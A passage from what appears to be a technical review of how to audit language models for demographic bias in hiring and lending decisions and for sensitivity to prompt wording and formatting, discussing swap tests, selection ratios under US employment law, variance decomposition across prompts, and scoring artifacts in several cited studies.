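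The larger audits mostly do not measure the effects of combining attributes. Arcuschin and colleagues change one attribute at a time, Rozado tests gender and ethnicity in separate experiments, and Karvonen and Marks leave combinations to future work. Gaebler and colleagues tested all eight combinations of race and gender, but their regression has only one term for each attribute, so it assumes that being a woman changes the rating equally for every race. Adding an interaction term would test that assumption without new model calls. The data from *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* could also show whether the effect of gender differs by race, because the paper tested gender on 24,024 pairs with each of two races, but its main figure for each model combines the results for both races.

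Bias mainly affects borderline applications, because a clearly excellent or hopeless one gets the same decision whatever name it carries. If a quarter of applications are borderline and an attribute shifts approvals by 15 points among those, the average gap across all applications is 3.75 points, close to the figure for religion. An auditor can detect this by removing the attribute, estimating each application's probability of approval, and reporting the gap separately for strong, borderline and weak applications.

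About 14% of the decisions in the religion test flipped, but flips in opposite directions partly cancelled out, leaving a net gap of only 3.7 points. If the approval rate was near 50%, religion's first-order index was about 0.14%, while its total index could have been anything up to about 14%. The data can't narrow this range because the researchers sampled only one answer per version, and a model can give different answers to identical prompts.

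### Small gaps and the law

A gap of 3.7 points is comparable to the one Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found among human employers in 2004. Résumés with White names received callbacks about 9.7% of the time and those with Black names about 6.5%, a difference of roughly 3 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their own effects as much smaller than the 50% gap in that study, but the 50% is the relative difference between the two callback rates.

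Small gaps also compound when a process has several stages. If one group passes each stage at 95% of the other group's rate, it passes all five stages of a five-stage process at about 77% of the other group's rate. When many employers use the same model, a candidate it marks down may face the same bias at each of them, whereas human recruiters' biases differ.

A fixed bias can pass or fail the American benchmark of 0.8 for the ratio between two groups' selection rates, depending on how selective the employer is. Suppose that ratings follow a normal distribution and that a model adds 0.1 standard deviations to one group's ratings:

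| Share selected overall | Favoured group | Other group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 1.8 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.14% | 0.87% | 0.27 | 0.77 |

As the employer becomes more selective, the gap in points shrinks but the ratio falls. When Gaebler and colleagues computed ratios for the real applicants, almost every model fell below 0.8 at some cutoff.

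Those ratios don't show that the models used race or gender, because the groups may have differed in their qualifications. A swap test holds qualifications fixed, but it can miss a model that disadvantages a group through other information in the file. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar signs from the real applications, the ratios hardly changed, and a simple classifier could still predict race and gender from what remained. In Rozado's experiment, removing the ethnicity label eliminated the small difference between ethnic groups, even though the names could still hint at ethnicity. But the documents were synthetic and the ethnicities were randomly assigned, so the rest of the text could not reveal a person's group as a real application can. The experiment is therefore weak support for Rozado's recommendation to mask applicants' identities.

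American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. A swap test is evidence about treatment and a selection ratio is evidence about impact, but neither is enough to decide a case. An employer may justify a disparity by showing that the criterion relates to the job, and a recruiter may have overruled the model. A gap that disadvantages men or White applicants can also be illegal, since the law protects them too. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish selection ratios by race and gender, but, as Gaebler and colleagues point out, the city's law doesn't require them to act on a disparity.

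## Formatting and wording of the prompt

The layout and wording of a prompt can change a decision even when the user and the applicant stay the same. A much-cited example comes from FormatSpread, a 2023 method for comparing a model's accuracy under different plausible prompt formats. Messing (2026) recounts in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Later studies disagree about how much of this sensitivity comes from the models and how much from the way researchers score the models' answers.

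### Splitting variance between questions and prompts

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed questions from existing benchmarks in 15 ways that should not affect the correct answer. The changes included typing errors, missing common words, different spacing, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, an added persona or emotional phrase, and paraphrases by GPT-4o. A judge model checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. But some changes were harsher than ordinary carelessness, since each word had a 50% chance of getting a typing error by default.

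The results for one model form a table of right (1) and wrong (0) answers. Here is an invented one with four questions in four versions:

| Question | Original | Typing errors | Quotation marks | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

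Half of the 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.25. The average of the last column, 0.094, is the part that comes from the prompt. The variance of the four shares around their mean of 0.5 is 0.156, which comes from some questions being harder than others. The prompt's share is therefore 0.094/0.25, or 37.5%.

This share is the total index of the prompt version, because it averages the variance that remains when the question is fixed. The first-order index, which measures only the differences in average accuracy between versions, is 12.5%, with accuracies ranging from 25% to 75%. The rest of the share, 25% of the variance, is interaction between version and question, since a version that changes the answer to one question may not change the answer to another.

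Romanou and colleagues found a prompt share of roughly half for most open models and more than 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. If a model is right 80% of the time, the total variance is 0.16, so a share of half means that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt give different results on about 16% of the questions. Most of these differences cancel when the auditor computes average accuracy.

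These shares are upper bounds, because the researchers ran each version only once and can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation between runs. The shares also depend on which changes the researchers chose, and harsher changes would raise them. They are too low in one respect, because they don't count switches from one wrong answer to another.

The next table shows the accuracy lost to the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

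| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on the original questions | 78.6% | 74.0% | 43.5% |

The largest drop, 21.6 points, came when Llama-3.1-8B was given the prompt in quotation marks. Picking the worst change in each group makes the models look more fragile than they typically are. Oddly, ten of the 15 changes, from spaces around punctuation to full paraphrases, lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Such different changes might have similar effects, or the original run could have gone unusually well. A second run would have helped to tell which.

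A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models on a benchmark in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two nearly equal models. The average rank correlation with the original order was still between 0.63 and 0.91 when the prompts contained no worked examples, so most changes did not overturn the whole ranking.

Reasoning before answering helped only slightly. With three of the most harmful changes to words, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

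### Deciding where to spend further calls

Messing separates the effect of wording from run-to-run noise by sending each version of a prompt several times. In a simplified form of the statistical model, each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item (the question or file), an effect of the prompt variant, an effect specific to that combination of item and variant, and noise that differs between repetitions. The full model also includes the temperature, the choice of language model, and further interactions.

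A small pilot study gives the variance of each part. The auditor can then predict how precise an average over *N* items, *V* variants and *R* repetitions would be:

Var(mean) = *σ*²(item)/*N* + *σ*²(variant)/*V* + *σ*²(item × variant)/*NV* + *σ*²(noise)/*NVR*

Adding items does nothing to the second term, and adding repetitions reduces only the last one.

An auditor can apply the same formula to the gap in a swap test. Suppose a pilot finds that the gap between Thomas and Maria has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between loan files and 2 points between wordings of the instructions. Let the interaction between file and wording have a variance of 50 square points, and the noise a variance of 100. With a budget of 1,000 swap tests, the standard error of the average gap depends on how the auditor spreads them:

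| Files | Wordings | Repetitions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 | 10, each used on 100 of the files | 1 | 0.8 points |

With one wording, the standard error can't fall below 2 points no matter how many files the auditor adds. The last design is the most precise because it averages over both files and wordings.

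Messing tested the approach on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and the three terms that involve the prompt for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. This is compatible with the much larger share in *Brittlebench*, because Messing's figure is for an average over 200 questions, where changes in individual answers largely cancel, and because the four wordings were ordinary instructions without typing errors.

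For MMLU, the design guided by the projections added questions first, then wordings once the questions ran out. At larger budgets, it had about half the error of a design with a single wording. Sending every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design across all budgets.

The best way to divide model calls among judges, wordings and repetitions differs between tasks. In a test of whether models' answers were safe, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, the wording alone for less than 0.5%, and the interaction between wording and judge for 12.4%. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% with nine times as many calls. A design with five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the original.

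A confidence interval that ignores the choice of wording and judge can also become misleading as the sample grows, because more data narrows it around the result for one particular setup. In an experiment on comparisons between chatbots' answers, Messing computed 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, these intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

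### What changes a political score

*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight open models on the Political Compass Test, using 300 combinations of language, instruction phrasing, answer key and other factors to measure how much each affected the score. Language often shifted the scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The instruction phrasing and the answer key (capital letters, small letters or numbers) also affected the scores. For the larger models, the factor with the smallest effect was quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory.

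These effects are small compared with those of an explicit persona. A Marxist persona put Gemma-3-12B at −7.4 on the economic axis, and a laissez-faire persona put it at 6.9. But a shift of half a point can reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

The effect of answer order can also be mistaken for ideology. With the standard order, a model that always picked the first option would score 4.4 points towards the authoritarian end. The researchers therefore reversed the options and the answer keys in some prompts and averaged the results, which gives such a model a score of zero. The smallest Gemma model scored close to zero, but its individual answers matched the expected political direction exactly as often as chance would predict, so its score reflects a weak response to the statements rather than centrist views.

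Always choosing the most probable answer, as software does at temperature 0, can exaggerate a model's sensitivity to wording. Suppose the probability of "agree" is 0.52 under one wording and 0.48 under another. Sampled answers would be split almost evenly under both wordings, but the most probable answer would switch from "agree" to "disagree". In the experiments, lowering the temperature reduced the variation in answers to the same prompt but increased the variation between prompts, and the total variation stayed roughly constant for the larger models. Scoring with token probabilities avoids exaggerating the effect of wording in this way.

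### Simple and complex interactions

Changing the format can also affect how a model combines the words of a question without changing its answer. Like Liu and Chu, who analysed why prompts with the same meaning can get different answers, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* looks for the causes of prompt sensitivity. It measures these internal changes by hiding different sets of words. For two words, the interaction is

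*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the log-odds of the correct answer with only those words visible. Larger sets follow the same pattern. For each important interaction, the metric divides the difference between two prompt templates by the interaction's average size under the two. The result is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign or disappears.

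In one example, the researchers changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template for a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, a relative change of 0.03. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, a relative change of 2.

The average over all important interactions ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3 across 50 open models. Models were less sensitive if they were larger, had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, or used all their parameters for every token instead of only some. Worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. All four factors mainly stabilised simple interactions, which were already the most stable, and had little effect on complex ones.

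Part of the difference between simple and complex interactions may come from how they are calculated. An interaction of two words combines four scores, while one of ten words combines 1,024. If a new template shifts every score by a small independent amount, the resulting error is 16 times as large for the ten-word interaction. Complex interactions could therefore look less stable even if the model processed them just as reliably.

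### When scoring causes the sensitivity

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. Some scoring methods search the answer for a fixed pattern, so they mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. Others compare the probabilities of fixed answer options, which may not match what the model would write.

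In one study, seven models answered the same questions in 12 templates, and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the written answers. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Switching to the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates, for four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92. A judge wasn't necessary for maths problems, where software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

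Messing's MMLU experiment supports the objection. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the longer responses before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this wording. Including it and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

*Brittlebench* may have the same problem, because its software accepts an answer only inside a particular tag. When the prompts included worked examples, quotation marks cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20% to 25%, so the model probably often left out the tag.

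A missing tag is a failure if the bank's software depends on it, but it doesn't mean the model's decision about the applicant changed. Auditors should therefore report unreadable answers separately from changed decisions.

Hua and colleagues' results also show that individual answers can change while average accuracy stays the same. When people judged the answers, only 73% of the questions had the same result under all 12 templates, ranging from 88% for short factual questions to 52% for very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence of stability, but more than a quarter of the questions changed between right and wrong at least once.

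Their agreement statistic, Fleiss's kappa, allows a comparison with *Brittlebench*. With 12 templates, the prompt's share of the variance is (1 − kappa) × 11/12, so the combined kappa of 0.81 gives about 17%. This is well below the half that Romanou and colleagues found for most open models, but it remains even when people score the answers.

Later experiments also found sensitivity that rigid scoring doesn't seem to explain. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images in 48 formats that differed only in the labels and punctuation of the answer options. The models' rankings often changed between formats, and failures to follow the answer instructions did not explain why. One cause was the way models split text into tokens. Some split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the token "A" that the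 model must answer with never appears in the prompt. These models often did worse in the affected formats. Gemma-3, which never merged the label with the bracket, varied least.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) has models turn written theories into programs and compares what the programs do on fixed numerical inputs, instead of matching answers.

### What newer models show

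Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 models as judges of other models' work. They sent each item in two wordings and repeated the prompts unchanged. They then subtracted the rate at which a judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt from the rate at which it disagreed across wordings. The judges could only choose from a few fixed answers, so differences in phrasing could not count as changed verdicts. The table shows the extra disagreement due to rewording, in percentage points:

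| Judge | Whether a statement is correct | Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.4 | 33.2 |

The newer models were steadier than the old Llama model, but rewording still affected them, especially when they had to give a rating. Rewording changed Claude Opus 4.7's coherence rating almost as often as it changed the average judge's. In the image experiment, GPT-5.2 nano and mini each varied in accuracy by about 4 points across the 48 formats, but mini, the larger model, did better in every format, so formatting did not change their ranking.

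Subtracting a judge's own noise can make an erratic judge look stable. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating only 63% of the time when the prompt was identical. Rewording the prompt reduced this agreement by just 0.2 points, but the ratings already varied so much that there was little room for a larger drop. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from a test where the judge gives the same answer to an identical prompt less than 90% of the time.

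### Formatting noise and small identity effects

A swap test uses the same layout and instructions for both applicants, so a format that raises every score by the same amount doesn't affect the gap. The gap may still depend on the format, though. In the invented pilot study with 1,000 loan files, a gap of 3.7 points under one wording is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. An average gap of the same size over ten wordings is 4.6 standard errors from zero, which is much better evidence that the model treats the groups differently in general.

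Changing a person's identity in a prompt also changes the prompt's wording. The tiny *p*-value for the religion gap in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions makes sampling error an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that religion caused the gap. A sentence of similar length and tone that didn't mention religion might have had the same effect, just as quotation marks can lower accuracy without adding any information.

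To check this, an auditor can make neutral edits to the same files, such as adding a sentence about the applicant's favourite season, and measure how much each changes the approval rate. If 20 such edits produce shifts with a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of 3.7 points is not unusual. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, religion is a much more likely explanation. The auditor should compare the average shift as well as the number of changed decisions, because neutral edits can also reverse many borderline decisions.

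The auditor also needs to repeat the original prompts unchanged, since otherwise the measured effect of the neutral edits includes the noise floor. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that review scientific papers, does this before it measures the effect of paraphrased instructions. The noise may also differ between tasks. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares factual questions with questions about beliefs, to separate general sensitivity to prompts from instability specific to opinions. A bank should measure formatting noise on its own loan files instead of using a figure from a multiple-choice test.

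Some formatting differences are related to identity. People who write in a second language may make more spelling and grammar mistakes, and both Gemma models in the lending audit favoured applications in flawless English. An auditor who treats such mistakes only as noise and averages over them can miss a disadvantage that falls mainly on one group.
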